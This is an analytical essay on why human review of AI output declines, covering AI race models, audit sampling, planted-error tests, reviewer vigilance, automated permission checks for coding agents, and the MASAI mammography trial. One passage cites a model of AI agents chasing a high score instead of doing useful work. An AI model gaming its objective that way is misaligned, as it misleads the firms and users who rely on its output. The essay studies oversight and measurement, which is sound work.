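In these two models, firms choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while a safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises steadily. When the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pattern of behavior is stable if neither firm gains by departing from it alone. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, but keeping to the safe pace is. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable.

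One of the paper's worked examples falls in this middle range. A leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing too, and 0.3396, about 1.5% less, if it slows to the safe pace until the rival catches up. If the firms start level and both keep to the safe pace, each earns 0.40 under the paper's formula, 16% more than the leader earns by racing. Two firms stuck at low review could likewise gain much by raising it together, though either would lose a little by raising it alone.

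In this model, more risk encourages restraint because a disaster ruins both firms. But when a firm's review misses an ordinary error, such as a fault in a payroll program, its rival suffers little and may gain its customers. The threat of shared ruin therefore gives firms a reason to be careful when developing the most dangerous AI, but little reason to avoid cutting review of everyday software.

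Restraint also depends on firms knowing what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that it is harder to sustain when a firm can build up hidden capabilities before deploying them, since the firm can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot start again once they stop. When risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If news of a stop travels too slowly, or the firms doubt that their rivals will ever stop, they can keep each other racing until disaster. The paper quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause or slowdown if their competitors joined in.

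A firm's review rate is probably harder to observe from outside than a pause in development. Rivals and customers can see a release, but they usually can't see whether anyone read the code. So even if two firms both wanted to restore review, each might need an outside auditor to confirm that the other had done so.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides the incentive to race into three parts. Each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Gan calculates how far a month's delay must reduce the catastrophe hazard before a racing lab will accept it. The answer is 8.3% a month:

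- Discounting accounts for 0.25%, because a lab would rather have its profits sooner.
- Shared hazard accounts for 0.50%, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.
- The contest accounts for 7.5%, because an earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize.

If one rule bound all three labs, only the 0.25% would remain. The critical stage of development would take 69 months instead of 18.

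Only the contest part is a delay cost in the sense used here. Discounting would affect a monopolist too. Shared hazard arises only when there is more than one lab, but it would lower care even if no customer ever switched, because some of the damage a lab causes falls on the other labs.

Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so the large contest part, 7.5%, is what the other two parts leave unexplained rather than a measurement. The contest's share of the overall risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes about 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39%. The two forces strengthen each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the risk between them.

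In Gan's model, labs respond to a mandatory increase in safety work by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe under racing from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. Similarly, firms required to review every change might cut testing to make up the lost time if the law didn't reduce what they lose from delay. Gan's joint optimum is the best outcome only for the labs, since it leaves out customers' benefits and losses to everyone else.

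*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about automation in general. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole cost saving. The worker then spends less, but the lost sales are spread across every firm in the industry, so each firm automates more than is best for all of them together. In the paper's illustration, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and other income replaces 30% of lost wages. By the paper's formulas, a monopolist would automate the amount that is best for the industry, two competing firms would automate 1.5 times that much, and a very large number of firms would automate twice that much.

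Their mechanism is lost demand, not errors or review. The same arithmetic would apply, though, if one firm's errors reached customers and made them distrust the whole industry's AI products, because rivals would share that damage too. Cooperation is harder in their model than in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's, because each firm does best by automating more whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement would therefore not hold, even if every firm could see what the others were doing.

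Together, these models make a good case that competition can push care below the level the firms would choose jointly. They offer much less support for a ratchet that keeps it there. None of them makes a firm pay to rebuild safety it has cut, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* firms can pause and resume freely. The case for a ratchet therefore depends on how much it costs real firms to restore safety.

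### When competition rewards careful review

Competition can raise L, the cost of an escaped error, as well as λ. Customers who suffer from a faulty product can leave for a rival, which they couldn't do if the seller were a monopolist.

Suppose that in the two-firm example each escaped error costs the firm another $200 in customers who leave. With both firms at 4.16 units of review, this exactly offsets the $1 delay cost, and neither firm cuts review. If they had already cut review to 3.28, the same $200 loss would lead them to return to 4.16, as long as restoring review was cheap. With a larger penalty, competition would raise review above the monopolist's level. Competition can therefore raise or lower review, depending on how strongly customers react to errors compared with delays.

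*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that firms building products on another company's AI model each invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Accidents raise a firm's costs, so a firm with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals. Suppose two firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety training data halves the number of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then put safety investment about 15% above the level that maximises industry profit, but still below the level that is best for the firms and their customers together. Two firms never exceed the second level. Three do if their products are close substitutes, and eight or more do even if their products are only halfway between unrelated and identical.

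This is a counterexample to the idea that competition always erodes safety, but it only partly applies to review. In Tsoy's model, safety investment means collecting more training data, which costs money but does not slow the firm down. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that AI does not let one firm drive the others from the market, whereas most race models assume a large prize for being first. Even under these assumptions, stronger competition can reduce total safety investment by shrinking the profits that pay for it. The company that supplies the AI model may also invest too little, because it cannot charge its customers for the full value of the added safety.

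Askell and colleagues argue that for the market to reward safety, companies and customers need accurate information about how safe a product is, customers must choose safer products, and companies must expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time. Liability adds to the incentive by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Pharmaceutical companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues suggest that they generally avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

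They also list ways these incentives can fail for AI. Customers often can't judge a complex system, and its developer may be overconfident about it. The harm may fall on people who never bought the product, or exceed what the company could pay. If the technology advances fast enough, a firm may secure a decisive lead before customers or courts react.

Human review is especially exposed to the first of these failures. Customers notice a late delivery at once, but they may not notice for months that nobody checked the work, and even then they may be unable to trace a particular loss to the lack of review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Reputation should therefore protect review best where errors are public and easy to attribute, as when a driverless car hits someone, and least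 where a flaw in a program can go unnoticed for a year, by which time the customer may have several suppliers to blame.

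## Why a falling review rate does not reveal its cause

Better AI and pressure from rivals can reduce review by exactly the same amount. With the exponential catch function and the same costs as before ($1,000 for an escaped error and $5 for a unit of review), a firm with no competitors puts 4.16 units of review into each item when its AI is wrong 8% of the time. If a new model halves the error rate to 4%, the firm cuts review to 2.77 units. It makes the same cut if the AI stays the same but a rival appears and each unit of review also costs the firm $5 in lost business.

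| | Before | Better AI | New rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error rate | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Delay cost per unit of review | $0 | $0 | $5 |
| Review effort per item | 4.16 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Catch rate | 87.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Errors reviewers find per 1,000 items | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Errors that escape per 1,000 items | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Escaped harm per item | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Harm averted by one more unit of review | $5 | $5 | $10 |

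Effort is the same in the last two columns because it depends only on the ratio of the harm that review can prevent to the full cost of reviewing. Halving the error rate and doubling the full cost both halve that ratio.

More reliable AI and costly delay can produce the same fall in the review rate. In the earlier example with three kinds of work, a new model cut every error rate by three quarters, and the justified review rate fell from 100% to a third. A delay cost of $15 per unit would have produced the same fall with the old AI. People would also have spent the same effort, 2.77 units, on the items they still reviewed, but average escaped harm would have been $30 per item instead of $7.50.

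More detailed records of review would therefore not separate the two causes. A count of the errors that reviewers find would not either, because it falls in both cases. An audit sample would help, because staff who thoroughly checked 500 random items would expect to find about 20 errors with the better AI and about 40 with the old one. They could also estimate the benefit of a little more review. With the better AI, the extra review would avert harm equal to its cost, while at the firm with a rival it would avert harm equal to twice its direct cost.

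### Dividing the fall between the two causes

Competition and better reliability can both reduce human review at the same time, and one event can trigger both. A new model that makes fewer errors may also help a company's rivals ship faster, so the company would fall further behind if it delayed.

With the exponential catch function, the two effects simply add up. If the error rate halves and the $5 delay cost appears, effort falls by 2.77 units, to 1.39, and each cause accounts for half of the fall. With a check that can find every error, they overlap. Suppose a complete check costs $20 and a rival adds a delay cost of another $20. The firm then does this much of a complete check on each item:

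| Raw error rate | No rival | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 4% | 75% | 50% |

Better AI alone would cut review by 12.5 percentage points, as would the rival alone, but together they cut it by 37.5. Removing the rival while keeping the better AI would raise review from 50% to 75%, reversing two-thirds of the fall. If the AI first returned to its old error rate, removing the rival would raise review by only 12.5 points, a third of the fall. The rival's share of the fall differs between the two cases because 12.5 points of the fall occur only when both causes are present.

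The definitions of reliability-driven and competitive decline require counting the effect of better AI first, because both compare what happened with a world without rivals. Without rivals, better AI would have lowered the review rate from 87.5% to 75%, so 12.5 points of the fall are reliability-driven and the other 25 are competitive. This order suits a regulator deciding what to do next, who might be able to ease competitive pressure but would not want the old AI back. It also attributes more of the fall to competition than the opposite order would.

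Competition also makes AI more reliable, because the companies that build models compete on quality. If their rivalry cut the error rate from 8% to 4%, a world without any competition would still have the old AI, and review would not have fallen. Comparing our world with that one would attribute the whole fall to competition, even though some of it was a sensible response to fewer errors. It is more useful to imagine the firm that does the reviewing without rivals but with the same AI. That is easy enough for a hospital that buys its software, but harder for Anthropic or OpenAI, which compete both to build better models and to ship the code those models write.

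### Too much output for the available reviewers

Review can also fall because output outgrows the time reviewers have, whatever the error rate. Patent offices show that a shortage of time can reduce review without competition, since applicants can't go to a rival office in the same country. Naito cites evidence that when promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, which are less valid on average. An examiner's promotion doesn't improve the applications, so better applications don't explain the reduced searching.

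A shortage of reviewers is hard to tell apart from a delay cost, because a long queue also makes each unit of review more expensive. If the cost per unit doubles to $10, effort falls from 4.16 to 2.77 units. Escaped harm rises to $20, and one more unit of review averts $10 of harm, the same as when the rival appeared. Whether the firm hires could separate the two explanations. A firm that is only short of reviewers gains by hiring more, since $5 of a new reviewer's time averts $10 of harm. If suitable people are available and the firm still doesn't hire them, a delay cost is the more likely explanation.

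Hiring may not solve a shortage of reviewers for long. By Naito's calculation, if the reviewing work grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed team of reviewers postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. A shortage also doesn't rule out competition as a cause of the falling review rate, because firms may be producing so much to keep up with rivals.

Practitioners mostly start with the volume of code when they explain changes in code review. Agarwal and colleagues used 3,100 articles and Reddit threads to map the causes and effects that practitioners describe. In these accounts, a heavier load makes reviewers skim, reduces their motivation, or leads teams to automate. Practitioners also say that polished AI code makes reviewers less careful. The links in the map are practitioners' beliefs and still need to be tested.

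### Trust, habit and rare errors

A firm may also reduce review because it trusts the AI too much. If the AI's error rate is still 8% but the firm believes it is 4%, the firm will choose 2.77 units of effort, and escaped harm will again be $20. Once someone measures the true error rate, a firm that was mistaken will go back to 4.16 units, while a firm under pressure from rivals may have known the rate all along and so have no reason to change its effort.

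In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model workers who divide limited time between doing each project well and finishing more projects. A more capable AI raises their total output if they judge it correctly, but can lower that output if they overrate it and reduce their effort too much. Review could therefore fall too far just after AI improves, even without competition.

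Less checking isn't always a sign of misplaced trust, however. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately left low-priority work unchecked. One started checking more after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

People also tend to miss things that are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect. When people search images for an uncommon type of blood cell, for example, they answer "no" more often and miss more of the cells. A second reviewer may not help much, since the same rarity biases both. As AI errors become rarer, the share of errors that reviewers catch can fall even if they review as many items for as long as before.

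An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests how quickly attention fades. The company's coding agent asks users for permission before it runs a command. The experiment had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Neither better AI nor a new rival can explain a fall within a single session. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest, and none of the testers had their own project at risk.

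Ordinary users of the agent approve 97% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They seem to save their attention for larger decisions. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

### The cost of keeping reviewers alert

A firm usually can't see how carefully a reviewer checks the AI's work, so it may pay for correct results instead. Bastani and Cachon (2025) found that paying this way becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a firm may respond by relying entirely on the AI, even when human review would give the best outcome. It may also delay adopting the AI, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

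In the review model, motivating a reviewer costs more as the AI's errors become rarer, because the reviewer's effort changes the result less often. Suppose each unit of effort costs the reviewer $5, and the firm pays a bonus for every item that turns out correct. To make 2.77 units of effort worthwhile for the reviewer, the bonus must be $500 when the AI is wrong 8% of the time, $1,000 at 4% and $8,000 at 0.5%.

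Yin and colleagues prove that every payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the payment needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit. They propose planting errors and paying reviewers for correcting them. If the firm plants an error in 5% of items, a bonus of $800 for each one caught would sustain the same 2.77 units of effort, at an average of about $30 per item whatever the AI's own error rate. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted errors, though, or they will check only those carefully.

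Reviewers have less reason to check carefully even without a bonus scheme. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard summarises Dell'Acqua's hypothesis that people who work with very good AI risk "falling asleep at the wheel". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a 2020 model in which workers gather less information when an AI often makes the decision. An organisation may then do better by leaving decisions to people, even if the AI predicts more accurately than they do.

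When a firm drops review because keeping reviewers vigilant has become too expensive, the decline is by definition driven by reliability. It can still leave too little review, because additional careful review might prevent harm that outweighs the cost of the reviewer's time.

### Automated reviewers in place of people

Firms can also replace human reviewers with automated ones. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for its coding agent on most individual and team plans. The check lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones, so users no longer approve each command. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), while the testers blocked 143 (13.6%). The testers caught only six that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

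On these figures, human approval of each command adds very little once the automated check is in place. Removing human approval could be justified even if the agent made as many mistakes as before and Anthropic had no competitors. But Anthropic sells the agent, and the change has commercial advantages. Team and enterprise customers who adopted the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests, although the more productive teams may have been the ones to adopt it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

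One OpenAI team gave several reasons for cutting human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built a product entirely with the company's Codex agent, merging about 1,500 pull requests in five months. People could review the changes but didn't have to, and agents took over almost all reviewing. The team cut review because human attention was scarce, the agents could run the program and test their own fixes, and, in Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The product's users were OpenAI staff and a few outside testers, so mistakes probably did less harm than they would have in a public release. None of these reasons shows what the team would have done if OpenAI had had no rivals.

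The apparent effect of automated review depends on which projects and reviews are counted. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests, of which 61% had no recorded review and 16% had a human reviewer. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, people reviewed 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. The overall review rate could therefore fall just because agents became more common in projects where people review little.

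People may also spend more effort on the changes they do review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. They may have found more problems in the AI-written code, or the easy changes may no longer have reached them.

### What software engineers report

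*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if firms believe human reviewers can't keep up.

The answers suggest that reviewers are overloaded and that automated review is spreading. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 67% said pull requests had grown, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those same agents had written. An earlier LeadDev report found that 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in 2025.

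Yet 82% in the later survey said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the bigger change may be in how much effort they put into review. In the same survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-written code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. These answers are self-reported and may be more flattering than the firms' records.

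Few of the firms could tell why their review had declined. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, while 30% said their organisations tracked AI use and 24% said they tracked no code review metrics.

### Three questions about a cut in review

With so many possible causes, it helps to ask three questions separately:

- **Was the cut justified?** Compare the harm that one more unit of review would avert with what that unit costs.
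- **Did rivals cause it?** Compare the cut with what the firm would have done without them, using the same AI.
- **Is it one-way?** See whether review returns when the reason for the cut goes away.

Competition can cause a justified cut in human review, for instance when customers gain more from faster delivery than they lose from the extra errors. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that pay for verification to stop AI agents from chasing a high score instead of doing useful work. These firms don't necessarily buy too little verification. A small coordinated cut would make society better off if the firms share no common risk. When they do share one, verification has the further benefit of making losses less likely.

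A cut in review can also be irreversible without competition, because people lose skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model, based on work by Singh and colleagues, in which people build skill by handling cases the AI gets wrong and lose it when they leave cases to the AI. Suppose handling one failure builds ten times as much skill as leaving one case to the AI destroys. To keep their skill constant, people must then handle 56% of cases themselves when the AI fails 8% of the time, and 83% when it fails 2% of the time. As the AI becomes more reliable, people therefore need to handle a larger share of cases, but the firm has less reason to let them.

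The size of this effect depends heavily on how much people learn from checking correct answers. If they learn half as much from a correct answer as from a failure, the required share rises only from 15.6% to 16.4% as the AI improves. Skill loss would then be much easier to prevent, and so less likely to make a cut in review permanent.

The table shows the effects expected from each cause acting alone. The value of review means the harm that one more unit of careful human review would avert, compared with the direct cost of the reviewer's time.

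| Cause | Raw errors | Value of review | When review falls | If pressure from rivals eases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable AI, with a well-informed firm | Fall | About equal to its cost | After the AI improves and the firm has checked that it has | Review stays low |
| Competition | Need not change | Above its cost | After rivals speed up or cut their own review | Review returns, unless restoring it costs too much (a ratchet) |
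| Too few reviewers | Need not change | Above its cost | When output outgrows the reviewers' time | Review returns only if output falls or the firm hires |
| Too much trust, or habit | May fall, but less than people think | Above its cost | Gradually, as people get used to the AI | Review stays low until an audit or a visible failure |
| Pay based on accuracy | Fall | Can be above its cost | As errors become rare | Review stays low until the firm changes how it pays |
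| Automated reviewers | Need not change | About equal to its cost if the automated reviewer is good, above it if not | When the firm introduces the automated reviewer | Review stays low, unless the firm automated mainly to keep up |

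## Error rates and the mistakes that reach users

If firms are reviewing less because AI makes fewer mistakes, the raw error rate should have fallen. A drop in the errors recorded in a firm's review log isn't enough to show this, because reviewers also log fewer errors when they read less.

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 changes a month, of which 200 are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the changes they read. When they read every change, they log 160 errors and 40 reach users. If the firm tells them to read a random quarter of the changes, they see about 50 errors and log 40. Logged errors fall by 75% and errors that reach users rise from 40 to 160, although the AI has not changed.

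| | Everything | Random quarter | Riskiest quarter | Random quarter, read hastily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Errors in those changes | 200 | 50 | 120 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Errors logged | 160 | 40 | 96 | 20 |
| Errors logged per 1,000 reviewed | 16 | 16 | 38.4 | 8 |
| Errors that escape | 40 | 160 | 104 | 180 |

Dividing logged errors by the number of changes reviewed corrects for reviewers reading fewer changes, but only if they choose them at random and read as carefully as before. In that case, they log 16 errors per 1,000 changes whether they read everything or a quarter. If they instead read the riskiest quarter, which here contains 120 of the 200 errors, the AI appears to make errors more than twice as often. If they hurry and catch only 40% of the errors in what they read, it appears to make errors half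 as often. A manager who believes the AI has improved may cut review again, and the log will then show even fewer errors.

### Measuring errors without reviewing everything

To find the raw error rate with an audit sample, the firm might pick 500 of the 10,000 changes at random, before anyone decides which ones deserve review, and have its best engineers check them thoroughly. They would expect to find about ten errors, or 2%, but ten errors in 500 changes are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 3.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, the firm would have to audit about 2,300 changes before the fall and another 2,300 after it.

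Auditors can also roughly estimate the catch rate by comparing the errors they find with those the ordinary reviewers found in the same changes. But if the auditors find ten errors and the ordinary reviewers caught eight of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A quicker method is for the firm to insert 100 known errors into changes awaiting review, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before release. If the reviewers find 80, the catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%.

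Planted errors are useful only if they are about as hard to find as the AI's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes testing this by dividing the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that the same reviewer misses. If reviewers miss 20% of planted errors but 40% of the AI's own, the ratio is 2, and a full review of the 10,000 changes lets 80 errors through instead of 40. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of flaw and recalculating it whenever the model changes. A simpler warning sign is a reviewer who never overrules an AI that an audit has shown to make mistakes.

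Ghanem also predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample of AI actions that are easy to undo will catch more errors than asking people to approve every action. Ghanem reasons that people who must approve everything stop paying attention. The prediction is plausible, but Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis for others to test and reports no experiment.

Even a good audit can mislead if the work changes. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 changes are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 2,000 are hard, with an error rate of 6%. That gives the original 200 errors. A new model halves both rates, and the firm then gives it 6,000 hard changes and 4,000 easy ones. The audit still estimates about 200 errors in 10,000 changes, though the new model would make only 100 on the old mix. The firm needs the old mix to tell whether the AI has improved, but it should use the current mix to decide how much to review,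 because its customers will meet the errors from that mix.

Errors also differ in the harm they do. Say 190 of the 200 errors cost $100 each and the other ten cost $20,000 each, for a total of $219,000. If a new model makes 95 of the cheap errors and 12 of the expensive ones, the number of errors falls by almost half, but their total cost rises by 14%. Because expensive errors are rare, a random audit will find few of them. The firm can audit risky changes more heavily and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If it audits one in five changes to its payment code and one in fifty of the rest, each error it finds in the payment code counts as five and each of the others as fifty.

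Some errors take months to appear. In July, changes from January have had six months to fail and changes from June only one, so the newer ones look safer even if they contain just as many errors. The firm should count failures over the same period after each change, perhaps 90 days, which means waiting until the end of September to judge June's work.

### Testing whether more review would pay

An audit sample can also show whether the firm has cut review too far, meaning that a little more review would prevent more harm than it costs. In the original example, 7,500 changes go unread after the cut. Suppose reading a change costs $12 and an escaped error costs $1,000, counting everyone's losses. The firm picks 1,000 of the unread changes at random and has its usual reviewers read them with their usual care, to learn what normal review would add. They would expect to catch 16 of the 20 errors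 in the sample, preventing $16,000 of harm for $12,000.

Finding 16 errors in a sample of 1,000 changes favours more review, but not conclusively. The long-run average could plausibly be from 9 to 26 per 1,000, and review breaks even at 12. If reviewers read 5,000 changes and caught 80 errors, the plausible range would be about 63 to 100, all above the break-even point of 60.

The test does not show why a firm cut review. Reviewers might find the same 16 errors whether the firm was matching a rival, couldn't hire enough engineers, or overrated its AI. Competition could be the cause even at a firm that passes, because the firm could cut review hastily after a rival's launch and pass only because a better model arrived a month later.

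### How much depends on the catch rate

A firm that guesses what share of AI errors its reviewers catch can badly misjudge how much review it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI, calculated how much human review 16 AI systems would need to reach a given level of reliability. The systems answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a person.

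The reliability of the AI and the reviewers together is

R = ca + (1 − c)h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the chance that a reviewed answer ends up right. Chatrath and colleagues measured c and a but had no clinicians review the answers, so they had to assume a value for h. Their main analysis uses 90%. They then repeated the analysis with other values, averaging over the 16 systems and 31 reliability targets.

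| Assumed chance that a reviewed answer ends up right | Average share of answers people must review |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38.9% |
| 95% | 44.6% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 80% | 76.3% |

Lowering the assumed reliability of reviewers from 90% to 80% adds 23 percentage points to the average review rate, with no change in the AI. At 80%, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target require people to review every answer. Review increases here because the firm has to meet a reliability target. A firm that only minimises cost might instead review less, since each review would prevent less harm.

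The chance that a reviewed answer ends up right depends on the catch rate. If half the answers sent for review are wrong, and reviewers correct every error they catch and never spoil a right answer, a catch rate of 80% gives the 90% chance used in the main analysis, and a catch rate of 60% gives an 80% chance. Catch rates can be much lower on other tasks. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

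To test the assumption, a firm can first calculate how often reviewed answers must end up right for its rule to meet its reliability target. The rule that Chatrath and colleagues chose for Claude Sonnet 5 meets a 76% target if reviewed answers end up right at least 67.7% of the time. The rule for GPT-5.4, which is almost equally accurate on its own, requires 80.5%, and the one for GPT-5.6 Luna requires 89.0%. The firm could then plant errors to see whether its reviewers are good enough for the rule it plans to use.

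The firm should also test any review rule on cases it did not use to choose the rule. When Chatrath and colleagues chose rules that only just met their targets on one half of the cases, 46% of the rules passed a statistical test on the other half, compared with 95% when they aimed five points above the target. The review rate also depends on what counts as an error. In 21.9% of the runs, the AI made a serious mistake in how it investigated the case, sometimes while still reaching the right answer. Counting all these runs as failures raises the average review rate from 53.0% to 69.8%.

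### Less reading in breast screening

Breast cancer screening is a well-supported example of people doing less checking without letting more mistakes through. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each scan. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce that work, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

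Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were supposed to look at the marks only after reading the scan themselves. The radiologists decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

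At least one person still read every scan, so the review rate stayed at 100%. But the AI group had 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692.

The researchers then waited at least two years to see which cancers screening had missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity...* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Screening did not detect these cancers, and doctors diagnosed them before the next screening round or within two years of the last scheduled one. They are the nearest equivalent to mistakes that reach users, although some may have grown too quickly for any reader to have seen them at screening.

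| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

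The trial tested whether AI-supported reading would raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so an increase that large is unlikely. The lower rate could be due to chance, although The ASCO Post headlined its report *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

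The rise in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance, but sensitivity would also rise if the AI helped radiologists find cancers that would never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Radiologists found three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts in each group, which is somewhat reassuring because these cancers are among the least likely to become dangerous.

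The trial is much better evidence than a review log because random assignment made the two groups alike and the main outcome included cancers that the readers had missed. Random assignment also rules out competition as the reason one group of scans got less reading. The trial shows that such a cut in reading can be safe, though a hospital that copies it may have reasons other than safety.

Gommers told The ASCO Post that MASAI "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still read each scan. Those radiologists did a lot to prevent false alarms. The software put 655 women's scans in its highest risk group. The researchers had told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9%. Recalling the other 400 could have increased the number of false alarms by about half.

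The trial also cannot separate the effects of the AI's two functions, selecting scans for a second reading and marking suspicious areas for the first reader. A hospital that used only the risk scores to cut readings might miss more cancers. A radiologist who knows that the software rated a scan low-risk may also look less carefully, and no second reader will check it. Sánchez cites smaller studies in which readers became much less accurate when the AI was wrong. In MASAI, radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a scan, in the AI group and 40 in the control group, but these numbers are too small to tell whether the difference was more than chance.

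*ScreenTrustCAD*, another Swedish trial, provides some evidence about removing readers. Radiologists and AI assessed the same women's scans. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.04. But radiologists still discussed the scans that the AI flagged before recalling anyone, so the trial did not test screening without people. The comparison also covers only cancers found at screening, whereas MASAI included those that appeared later.

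MASAI's results may not carry over to other settings, either. The trial used one AI system and one make of scanner in a country where few women are recalled, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening scans.

### Less review and more incidents in software

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 software developers in more than 4,000 teams. It reports that as teams went from low to high use of AI, code changes merged without any review, by a person or an AI, rose by 31.3%. Incidents, which are failures in live systems such as outages and security breaches, rose by 242.7% per merged change.

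Faros AI compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. It adjusted for differences between companies and reported only measures with data from at least six companies and a statistically significant correlation with AI use. Comparing each team with itself removes lasting differences between teams. But AI use was rising throughout the period, so the high-use quarters mostly came later. Other changes in the meantime could have affected the results, such as a company gaining customers, losing experienced staff or recording incidents more thoroughly. No comparable group of teams kept its AI use low, so there is no way to check whether such changes did affect the results.

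Faros AI also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells software that measures how engineering teams work, and it advises readers to track their incidents and reviews.

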